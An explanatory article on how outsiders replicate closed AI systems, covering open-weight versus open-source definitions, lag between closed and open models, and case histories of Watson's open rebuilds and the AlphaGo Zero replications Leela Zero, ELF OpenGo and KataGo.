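# Open replication of proprietary AI systems and the spread of frontier capability beyond the major labs

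## What it means to replicate a closed AI system

Companies that build artificial intelligence often keep their systems closed. They run a system on their own computers and let customers send it questions, without giving them a copy. In open replication, outsiders build a system that performs as well, without a copy of the original, and publish the result. The practice goes back at least to the open counterparts of Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Since then outsiders have matched, or tried to match, closed programs that play Go, predict the shapes of proteins, write text and break into computers.

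Replication changes who can use a capability and who can control it. A company can shut down a service or block a customer who asks for help with a crime, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Governments, like competitors, therefore care about how long the open version takes to arrive.

### The parts of a model

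A model's architecture is the plan for a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The plan leaves open the values of billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets. To train a language model, software starts with random weights, computes the model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of one) in a stretch of text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a program to run them has a working copy of the model and can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

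The other ingredients are easiest to see in a project that published them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage. The team released 21.6 terabytes of training data for the family and 17 collections of code. The team's own software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of that data. According to the team, developers of open models rarely disclose the tools that produce their data, so even a reader who knows the full architecture may be far from able to repeat the work.

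Replication also requires training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for every weight in use. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion of its weights on any one token, so the first stage of training, on 15.1 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. A rival with the architecture, the data and the code still has to buy or rent the machines to perform them.

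A company that offers its model only as a service can withhold all of this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and gives text back. The customer doesn't see the weights or the probabilities that the model gave to other possible answers. The customer also can't be sure how much of an answer comes from the model, because the company may add hidden instructions to the question, run a web search, or filter the reply. The product an imitator is trying to match can also change under the same name. The paper cites tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the March and June 2023 versions of the same model differed by up to 60 percent at telling whether a number is prime.

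Companies have also grown more secretive, if the best available measure is right. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the criteria changed and new companies were added, but most of the companies graded in both years did worse. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, even though all three let the public download their models' weights.

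### Open-weight and open-source

That score makes sense once one distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer releases nothing else. Open-source AI is a stricter category. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

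| Can the public get it? | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and code to run the model | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Training data | No | Rarely | Yes, or a full description where sharing is not possible |
| Freedom to use it for any purpose | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fits the first category but not the second. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, and anyone with 1.56 terabytes of storage can download them from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. K3 falls outside the second category for two reasons. First, Moonshot has not disclosed how much training data it used or how it collected and labelled the data, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model for its own customers. Second,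 the licence, also on Hugging Face, requires some businesses to get Moonshot's permission before using K3 commercially. A business needs a separate agreement if it sells access to models and its group takes in more than 20 million dollars in twelve months. Moonshot attached similar conditions to K3's stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

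K2-Horizon comes much closer to the stricter standard, with its data, code, training logs and 380 intermediate versions all public. It is not officially certified, because the Open Source Initiative does not certify models. But the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists how some existing models did when volunteers tested them against the definition during drafting. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute AI2, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, both of which many people called open source, failed.

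Some critics think even this standard is too low. The security expert Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, objects that a developer can meet it while keeping training data secret. He considers the data a neural network's source code because the data programs the network. The Open Source Initiative replies that hospitals cannot publish patient records, that copyright law may allow a developer to train on a text but not to share it, and that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use the original training data.

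A person who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and fine-tune it without knowing what Moonshot trained it on. The lack of training data and code is a problem for auditors who want to trace a fault to its source and engineers who want to build the next model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative makes the same complaint about weights-only releases. These releases spread a capability widely but leave the knowledge of how to produce it with a few companies.

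### How a capability gets out

A capability can spread beyond its first developer in four ways. Outsiders can rebuild the system from the developer's published description, as volunteers did when they made Leela Zero after reading about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. They can also train their own model on the closed system's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A rival can develop the same ability independently and then release the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a closed model that works through a problem at length before answering. Finally, the weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights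 did in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

A leak is not strictly replication, since the public gets the original system. The other routes overlap, and "independent" work draws on many shared methods. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that Kimi K3 contains a space-saving component essentially the same as one in NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra. The K2-Horizon team took the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's published Qwen3 and followed a DeepSeek design for two others.

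It can also be hard to tell from outside which route a developer took. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics, despite its high marks elsewhere, could be a sign of distillation. But the same unevenness would also appear if a company had put most of its effort into the best-known tests.

The "open community" behind this work at first consisted largely of students and volunteers. Two recent master's graduates of Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and EleutherAI started the following year as a group of enthusiasts on a chat server. Universities and non-profits still produce many of the most complete releases, including K2-Horizon, but the strongest open-weight models now come from well-funded companies. One of them, Moonshot, has backing from Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest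 technology firms, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*.

Companies release weights for business reasons and can stop for the same reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter forecast, predicts that Chinese open-weight developers may run into funding trouble before the end of 2026, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. A volunteer project can also run out of money, and it could not have trained a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

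### Same method, same score, same usefulness

"Replicating" an AI system can refer to quite different achievements. In the strictest sense, it means that someone else repeats the original method. K2-Horizon makes this possible for anyone with enough compute. A closed model's method is secret, so outsiders can seldom check whether they have repeated it. A faithful repetition also may not produce an identical model. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that training is hard to reproduce reliably, even for a system's own creators.

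Most claims of replication are about scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that different models attempt. Kimi K3 did very well by this standard. Moonshot AI's figures on Hugging Face give it 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, all three score within a point of one another. The gap is wider on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3. Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the launch announcement, concedes that the model trails both overall.

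Even a clear lead on a benchmark can partly reflect the test conditions. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. But Anthropic's service switched to a fallback on 35 percent of the tasks, which Moonshot notes may have lowered Fable 5's result. Michaelov and colleagues describe the same difficulty, that testers measure a whole product, including the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harm, and cannot isolate the model inside.

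Equal usefulness in practice is harder to establish, and the evidence for it in K3's case is weaker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, reports results from a simulated multi-step hacking exercise. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the exercise once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures compare raw ability, and an ordinary customer of those models would get less.

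One exercise in one field proves little about office work or programming, but there are other signs that benchmark scores overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects judges closed models to be "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores, though this is an experienced observer's opinion and hard to test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, provides firmer evidence. It finds that open models trail by roughly twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public questions, which developers can train on. It cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. This may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

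### Lag

Lag is the time between the first closed system to reach a level of performance and the first open one to reach it. An invented example:

If in January a closed model becomes the first model of any kind to score 80 percent on a test, and in July the first open-weight model reaches that score, the lag at 80 percent is six months.

The closed model's developer may have reached 90 percent by July. That would not change the lag at 80 percent, but it would start a separate lag at 90 percent, lasting until an open model reaches that score. A lag can therefore be measured only after an open model has caught up. In the example, July's best open model is as good on that test as January's best closed one, but how long open developers will need to reach 90 percent is still unknown. The lag also depends on what counts as a match, since a model can equal a rival's score months before it becomes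 as useful, or without ever becoming as useful.

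## IBM's Watson and its open counterparts, 2011 to 2026

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, and in February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two highest-ranked players. IBM published detailed accounts of how Watson worked, and two university groups wrote similar open programs, but neither came close to Watson's accuracy. Open language models eventually did, although nobody had designed them to play *Jeopardy!* and they use almost none of Watson's methods.

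In *Jeopardy!* the clues are statements, and players name the person or thing that fits. The first player to press a buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs money, so a good player has about three seconds to judge how likely an answer is to be right before pressing. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) found about 2,500 types of answer, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common types covered less than half the sample, so IBM could hardly build a database for each type. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. For the rest it had to work from ordinary text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles, which IBM stored locally because the rules allowed no internet connection during play.

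### How Watson answered a clue

IBM called the design DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of it with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned a month after Nixon resigned.

The first step is question analysis. Software breaks the sentence into its grammatical parts and finds the focus, the words that the answer could replace to make a true statement. Here the focus is "he", which also shows that the answer should be a man. Some clues need more work at this stage. One asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the software had to find the four countries before comparing them.

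The next step, candidate generation, is a wide search for anything that might be the answer. According to Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues in *Finding needles in the haystack*, Watson used words from the clue to retrieve up to 50 long documents, five short ones and about 20 brief passages. Names in the passages became candidates, as did the title of any encyclopedia article that matched the clue as a whole. This produced several hundred candidates, which for the pardon clue would include both Nixon and Ford. If the right answer was missing from the list, no later step could add it. Excluding certain puzzle clues that needed special treatment, the list contained the right answer for 87.17 percent of the 3,344 clues IBM had set aside for testing.

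Quick checks then cut the candidates to about 100. Watson looked for evidence on each one by repeating the search with the candidate's name as a required word. For Nixon, one result was the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 separate programs then scored the evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the sentence, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for long matching sequences, such as the date. These two programs gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because both names occur in the sentence. A third compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence and found that only Nixon received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

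A single scorer could be badly wrong. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, includes an example clue about the "liquid" around a cell's nucleus. The scorer that checked whether a candidate was a liquid gave plasma 0.7 and cytoplasm, the right answer, 0.2. Watson therefore had to combine many scores instead of eliminating candidates based on any one of them.

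Before combining them, it merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Nixon" and "Richard Nixon". It then turned each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes this as several stages of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In its basic form, one stage works like this:

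confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the scores, and the b's are weights that IBM's software learned from clues with known answers. The confidence is 50 percent when s is 0 and 88 percent when s is 2.

As a last step, Watson decided whether to answer, buzzing only if its confidence in the top candidate passed a threshold that changed during the game. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, reports that the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind and had to take risks. IBM tuned this strategy on simulated games. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) describes the resulting thresholds as surprisingly aggressive for the first chance at a clue and surprisingly conservative after an opponent had already missed.

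At the end of each game, every remaining player must answer, however low their confidence, so Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" with 14 percent confidence. Its confidence in Chicago, the right answer, was 11 percent. A rule that answers must fit the category would have prevented this, but the team had tried such rules and found they did more harm than good. When the engineers required answers about months to be one of the usual twelve, Watson could no longer answer "Ramadan" to a clue about the Muslim calendar.

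Watson took two hours to answer each clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory, according to slides from IBM Research (2010), and cut the time to about three seconds.

### How accurate it was

Watson could decline to answer a clue, so it has two accuracy scores. By 2010, when it answered only the 70 percent of clues on which it was most confident, it got about 85 percent of them right. It scored lower when IBM made it answer every clue, and that score is the one comparable with those of programs that always answer.

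*Empirical Methods in an Open Domain Question Answering System* (Gallagher, 2015) cites forced-answer accuracy figures from IBM's published results. IBM's starting system answered about 15 percent of questions correctly in 2007, the first version of DeepQA reached 30 percent that December, and Watson had reached 68 percent by April 2010. IBM's own paper gives 13 percent for the starting system.

At the start, an open program was as good as IBM's. OpenEphyra, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, scored under 15 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues when IBM tried it with little adaptation, and IBM's own program also scored under 15 percent. About 20 IBM researchers and engineers then worked for three years to put IBM's program ahead.

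### What IBM published and what it kept

IBM published a good deal about how Watson worked. Besides the 2010 overview, it filled an issue of its research journal with papers on Watson in 2012. The table of contents, which Durusau (2014) reproduces in *This Is Watson*, has 17 entries, on topics from parsing and search to betting strategy.

Much of the software and data behind Watson was also free to use. Watson used two open-source search engines, Indri and Lucene, and drew on public databases such as DBpedia, which holds facts extracted from Wikipedia. Every component of DeepQA ran inside UIMA (Unstructured Information Management Architecture), a framework IBM researchers had designed to let separate text-analysis programs work on the same document and share their results. IBM released UIMA as open-source software, and the non-profit Apache Software Foundation took over its maintenance.

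But UIMA only connects the components. IBM does not appear to have released the scoring programs, the weights that combined their results or the prepared collection of texts. Gallagher described his own program as the first freely available one of its kind that he knew of, which suggests that IBM's code was not public.

Early in the Watson project, IBM's researchers spent many months programming other people's published methods and found that the results seldom carried over to a new system. They concluded that how they combined methods mattered far more than any particular method. A reader of the 17 papers would have had to rediscover much of that combination by experiment.

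### The rebuilds

Watsonsim came closest to a direct copy of Watson. Students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte began it as a one-semester project in spring 2014, using lecture material from IBM. One of their supervisors, Wlodek Zadrozny, had co-written IBM's paper on gathering Watson's texts, so the team could draw on more than the publications. Gallagher, Zadrozny and colleagues reported in *Watsonsim* (December 2014) that the system correctly answered 18.7 percent of 1,000 *Jeopardy!* clues by the end of the semester.

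Watsonsim's biggest weakness was search. The right answer was on its list of candidates for only 49.7 percent of clues, so even perfect scoring would have left it below 50 percent. It took its answers mainly from the titles of Wikipedia articles. Unlike Watson, it could also search the web, but Microsoft's Bing allowed only 5,000 automated searches a month, enough for two full measurements in the semester. When the students added Wikipedia's alternative article titles, the right answer appeared on the list more often, but accuracy fell from 12 to 6 percent because so many wrong answers were added too.

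Work continued for another year. The project had 17 contributors in all, though Gallagher wrote most of the code. By 2015 the rebuild's accuracy had reached 41 percent, though this was the best of many measurements and may slightly overstate its performance. IBM's own system had already passed 50 percent by September 2008.

Watsonsim also lacked Watson's ability to decline to answer and to switch sections of the pipeline on and off while running, and it used only simple rules to merge equivalent candidate answers. Gallagher deliberately left out the option to decline because no money was at stake. The team made little use of UIMA, at first because the students didn't know it and later because Gallagher found it too cumbersome for a small project.

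The difference in computing power may have mattered more. IBM ran over 5,500 experiments in three years, at about 2,000 processor-hours each, or some 11 million hours in total. Watsonsim's developers ran over 5,600, but mostly on a 40-core university cluster that could have supplied about 700,000 processor-hours in two years of continuous use. As a result, Gallagher could not keep the final scoring formula well tuned. There were 14,400 combinations of settings, and testing one on a tenth of the data took more than four processor-days.

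YodaQA, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, borrowed the outline of DeepQA and used UIMA. Its developers wanted a general program for answering factual questions, with as few handwritten rules as possible. They tested it on questions from TREC, a series of US government-sponsored tests for search systems, rather than on *Jeopardy!*. In 2015 Baudiš and Šedivý, in *Modeling of the Question Answering Task in the YodaQA System*, reported 32.6 percent on a set of 430 hand-cleaned questions and 25.1 percent on unmodified TREC questions. The project's page, brmson's *YodaQA*, describes the program as "embarrassingly often wrong", but anyone with eight gigabytes of memory could run it.

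Watsonsim and YodaQA were tested on different kinds of question, so their scores of 41 and 32.6 percent can't be used to rank them. TREC questions are plainly worded, while *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and misdirection. The cleaned-up TREC set is easier still, because its authors removed ambiguous and outdated questions. Gallagher notes that DeepQA did about equally well on both kinds of question, but only after IBM had adapted it to TREC. OpenEphyra got 45 percent on one set of TREC questions with a live web search, and under 15 percent on *Jeopardy!*.

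In a rough comparison on TREC questions, YodaQA did much worse than Watson. Watson's DeepQA system scored 67 percent in 2010 after adaptation and 51 percent without it. The exact questions may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### A language model instead of a pipeline

In August 2026, Noever and McKee reported testing Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba with about 14 billion weights, on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 1984 to 2025. Their paper, *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, describes storing each weight at low precision so that the model fit in a 9-gigabyte file. The run took 4.6 hours on one graphics processor. The model had to answer every clue, and it got 67.0 percent right.

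| System | Date of result | Questions | Right when answering all |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system | 2007 | *Jeopardy!* | 13–15% |
| First version of DeepQA | December 2007 | *Jeopardy!* | 30% |
| Watson | April 2010 | *Jeopardy!* | 68% |
| Watson | February 2011 | The televised match | 75.4% |
| Watsonsim | Spring 2014 | 1,000 *Jeopardy!* clues | 18.7% |
| Watsonsim | 2015 | *Jeopardy!* | 41% |
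| YodaQA | 2015 | TREC, cleaned up | 32.6% |
| YodaQA | 2015 | TREC, unmodified | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | August 2026 | 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | August 2026 | 8,950 clues from 2025 onward | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | August 2026 | 1,384 *Jeopardy!* clues | 73.9% |

A model like Qwen2.5 runs none of Watson's steps as a separate program. Like GPT-2 and GPT-3, it learned to predict text, in its case from 18 trillion tokens, and it answers clues from its weights without searching any documents. Noever and McKee think the largest gain is in handling awkward wording, which IBM had to program piece by piece. Their results fit that view, since the model did almost as well on the clues worth the most money (64 percent) as on those worth the least (71 percent). It did worst on clues that depend on the letters and sounds of words, scoring 58 percent on wordplay against 88 percent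 on science.

The language model also removed the need to reconstruct IBM's combination of scorers, the problem that had stopped the rebuilds. Alibaba had paid for a huge general training run for its own reasons and then released the resulting model, which had gained Watson's abilities as a by-product.

### Whether the model really matches Watson

The 75.4 percent figure for Watson comes from O'Leary's analysis of the televised match in *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*. The match had at most 122 clues over two games, so chance alone gives a margin of about eight points either way. The 68 percent figure from April 2010 is more reliable, since IBM used test sets of more than 2,000 clues, but Watson improved between then and the broadcast. The 9-gigabyte model was therefore about level with the Watson of spring 2010 and probably somewhat behind the one that appeared on television.

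The clue sets also differ in a way that favours Watson. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed special instructions from the host. Noever and McKee scored every clue in their collection, apparently including those that were nearly impossible to answer without the missing picture.

Marking is harder to judge. IBM had experts check Watson's answers and add valid alternatives to the answer key (Ferrucci and Brown, *AdaptWatson*, 2012). Noever and McKee used software that compares the words in the model's answer with those in the official one and accepts a close match. They call the resulting score a lower bound, because the software can reject correct answers that are worded differently, and they estimate that a second check by a language model would add three to five points. But this matching can also be too lenient. In its usual form, it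 accepts an answer whose words all appear in the official one, so "John Adams" would be accepted for "John Quincy Adams". How often that happened is unclear.

The most obvious objection is that the model memorized the answers. Old *Jeopardy!* clues are all over the internet, and it probably saw many of them in training with their answers. To test for this, Noever and McKee looked separately at 8,950 clues broadcast from 2025 onward, which the model could not have seen because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. It still got 65.0 percent right, so recalling exact clues explains little of the score. Familiarity with the show may explain more, since its writers return to the same subjects and a new clue can closely resemble an old one.

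Noever and McKee go too far when they apply this test to Watson. They write that Watson would score zero on new clues "by construction", because IBM had fixed its texts and formulas in advance. But the clues in the televised match were new to Watson, and by Noever and McKee's own figures it answered three quarters of them correctly. IBM's test clues were also new to it; Ferrucci and Brown insist that test data never went into training. Watson could not have answered a clue about an event after 2011, but Qwen2.5 has the same limitation for events after its own training. Most clues are about older subjects. Watson could easily have handled a clue written in 2025 about Nixon's pardon, though nobody has tested its overall performance on recent clues.

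The open model has not been shown capable of replacing Watson as a contestant, either. On the show, a player who buzzes and is wrong loses money, so a contestant has to judge when to answer. Watson was right on 94.1 percent of the match clues for which its confidence was high. Noever and McKee tested their model's knowledge by making it answer every question, and did not measure how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

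### How long it took

On accuracy alone, the open result closest to Watson's comes from a smaller test in the same paper. Noever and McKee ran five open-weight models on 1,384 clues, this time using a language model to accept correct answers that the word-matching had rejected. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger 19-gigabyte version, got 73.9 percent, within two percentage points of Watson's score in the match. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 67.9 percent, almost exactly Watson's level in April 2010.

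The test dates from August 2026, fifteen and a half years after the match, but the models are older. Qwen2.5 came out thirteen years and seven months after the match, so the lag was no longer than that. If Watsonsim's 41 percent in 2015 was the best open systems could do at the time, the lag was also more than four years. Open systems seem far more likely to have caught up in the 2020s than soon after 2015, since even for closed chatbots, O'Leary's finding that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were about as accurate as Watson on its high-confidence clues dates only from 2023. An open model older than Qwen2.5 may well have been good enough, and testing one on the same clues would narrow the range.

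## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the volunteer Go and chess programs

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was much easier to copy than Watson, which had dozens of separate scoring programs. AlphaGo Zero's method fits on a few pages and needs no data beyond the rules of the game. When DeepMind published it in October 2017, outsiders lacked only the weights and the computers that had produced them. Less than seven months later, an open program had beaten top professionals.

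In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They score by surrounding territory and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. DeepMind's first AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. It had learned from records of human games before playing against itself.

Nobody published a successful rebuild of the original AlphaGo. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributes this to the difficulty of getting hundreds of thousands of master-level games. That is probably only part of the reason, since other groups, including a Facebook researcher's, had been training Go networks on human games since 2015. AlphaGo Zero removed this difficulty by learning without human games.

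### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single neural network that takes a board position as input. It outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and a value, v, which estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

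Before each move, the program improves on the network's proposals by looking ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network then evaluates that position. At each step along the way, the simulation picks the move with the highest total of two numbers:

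- Q, the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move
- U, a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it

Early simulations therefore favour the moves to which the network gives high probability. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more tries, so later simulations concentrate on moves that have turned out well. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide to strong moves than p.

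The program plays both sides of a game this way until one side wins, and records the result as z, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity over many recorded positions:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes differences between the probability the network gives each move and the share of simulations the search spends on it. If the network gave a move 5 percent and the search spent 60 percent of its simulations on it, training raises the network's probability toward 60 percent. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. In self-play training, the improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

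After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. This larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The new program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28 without losing any.

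### What the volunteers were missing

DeepMind released neither its code nor its weights, and its papers left out some settings. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) discovered these gaps when they rebuilt the system at Facebook for *ELF OpenGo*. One missing setting was the constant that sets the size of the bonus U. The team found a workable value by trial, settling on 1.5 after 0.5 and 5.0 produced weaker programs. These gaps were small compared with what Watson's imitators had to work out.

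Computing power was a bigger problem. The day after the paper appeared, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto rebuilt the larger network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end graphics card for home computers. In *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), he told a mailing list of Go programmers that the card would need about 9.3 seconds to choose a move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4.

We can use those measurements to estimate how many home machines would have matched DeepMind's 40-day run. We assume that a game lasts 200 moves (Pascutto's guess), that every machine has the same card and never stops, and that training the network adds no time because other machines do it in parallel.

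29 million games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years on one machine

1,700 years ÷ 40 days ≈ 15,600 machines

Pascutto expected about 10 volunteers, or 80 with a lot of luck, which meant waiting between 20 and 170 years. He asked the list whether he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere". He hadn't; DeepMind had used a very large number of machines. At 0.4 seconds a move, its shorter run of 4.9 million games in three days implies about 1,500 games in progress at any moment.

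The programmers on the list instead found ways to reduce the computation. A smaller network would cut it by a factor of about eight, and running 400 simulations per move rather than 1,600 would cut it by another factor of four. Together, these changes would reduce the 15,600 machines to about 490, or to 53 running for a year. The resulting program would be weaker, but its games could later help train a bigger network.

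### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, six days after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper. The project page described it as an open-source AlphaGo Zero that lacked only the weights. To produce them, volunteers used their computers to play games with the current network and sent in the records, which the project used to train the next network.

The project began with small networks and moved to larger ones as progress slowed. By April 2018 it had the strongest Go program that anyone could download. It took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about a later program. Software bugs slowed the early part of the run, and the project later took some of its training games from Facebook's stronger networks rather than its own.

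Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's developers, led a chess version called Leela Chess Zero, which first appeared in January 2018. The chess writer Albert Silver (2018) reported in *Leela Chess Zero* that by late April the program was playing at a rating of about 2700 on good hardware. A few dozen human players had ratings that high, though ratings for people and programs are not strictly comparable. Stockfish was already open and superhuman, so the volunteers added a second way of playing well rather than opening up a closed capability. A later version of Leela Chess Zero won a cup for chess programs in 2023.

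### ELF OpenGo

Facebook could apply DeepMind's method on hardware closer to DeepMind's. Its researchers started work early in 2018 and released the code and trained weights on 2 May. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players. The record later grew to 20–0. The program ran on a single graphics processor and took 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time.

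It also beat Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. Facebook first announced a score of 200–0, then found that its set-up had given Leela Zero too little time and replayed the match.

The first model was not itself reproducible, because the team had changed the code during training. They fixed this with a second run, which used 2,000 graphics processors to play about 20 million games over 16 days and passed human level after nine days. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced the release of the retrained model, which was stronger than the first.

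ELF OpenGo and AlphaGo Zero both had trouble with "ladders", chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board and that human beginners soon learn to read. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. This suggests that Facebook had reproduced how AlphaGo Zero learned as well as how strongly it played.

The two programs' relative strength is less certain. Tian and colleagues call their program "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks, but outsiders couldn't test this in a match because DeepMind hadn't released its weights. An open program beat top professionals in May 2018, about 26 months after AlphaGo did in March 2016. For most of that time, outsiders had no published method that worked without human games. Once they had one, a large company needed six and a half months to reach that level.

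### KataGo

David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, began KataGo as a personal project and released it in February 2019. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), he reports training it for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo had taken about 74 processor-years on the same type of chip. KataGo was also slightly stronger, beating ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games when both programs used 1,600 simulations a move.

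Wu kept DeepMind's basic loop and changed what the program learned from each game. He measured the effect of each change by leaving it out of a two-day training run and recording how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Change | How it works | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score | The network also predicts the final score and who will hold each point, so a lost game shows which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 |
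| Whole-board summaries | Some layers combine information from the entire board, where ordinary layers see only nearby points | 1.60 |
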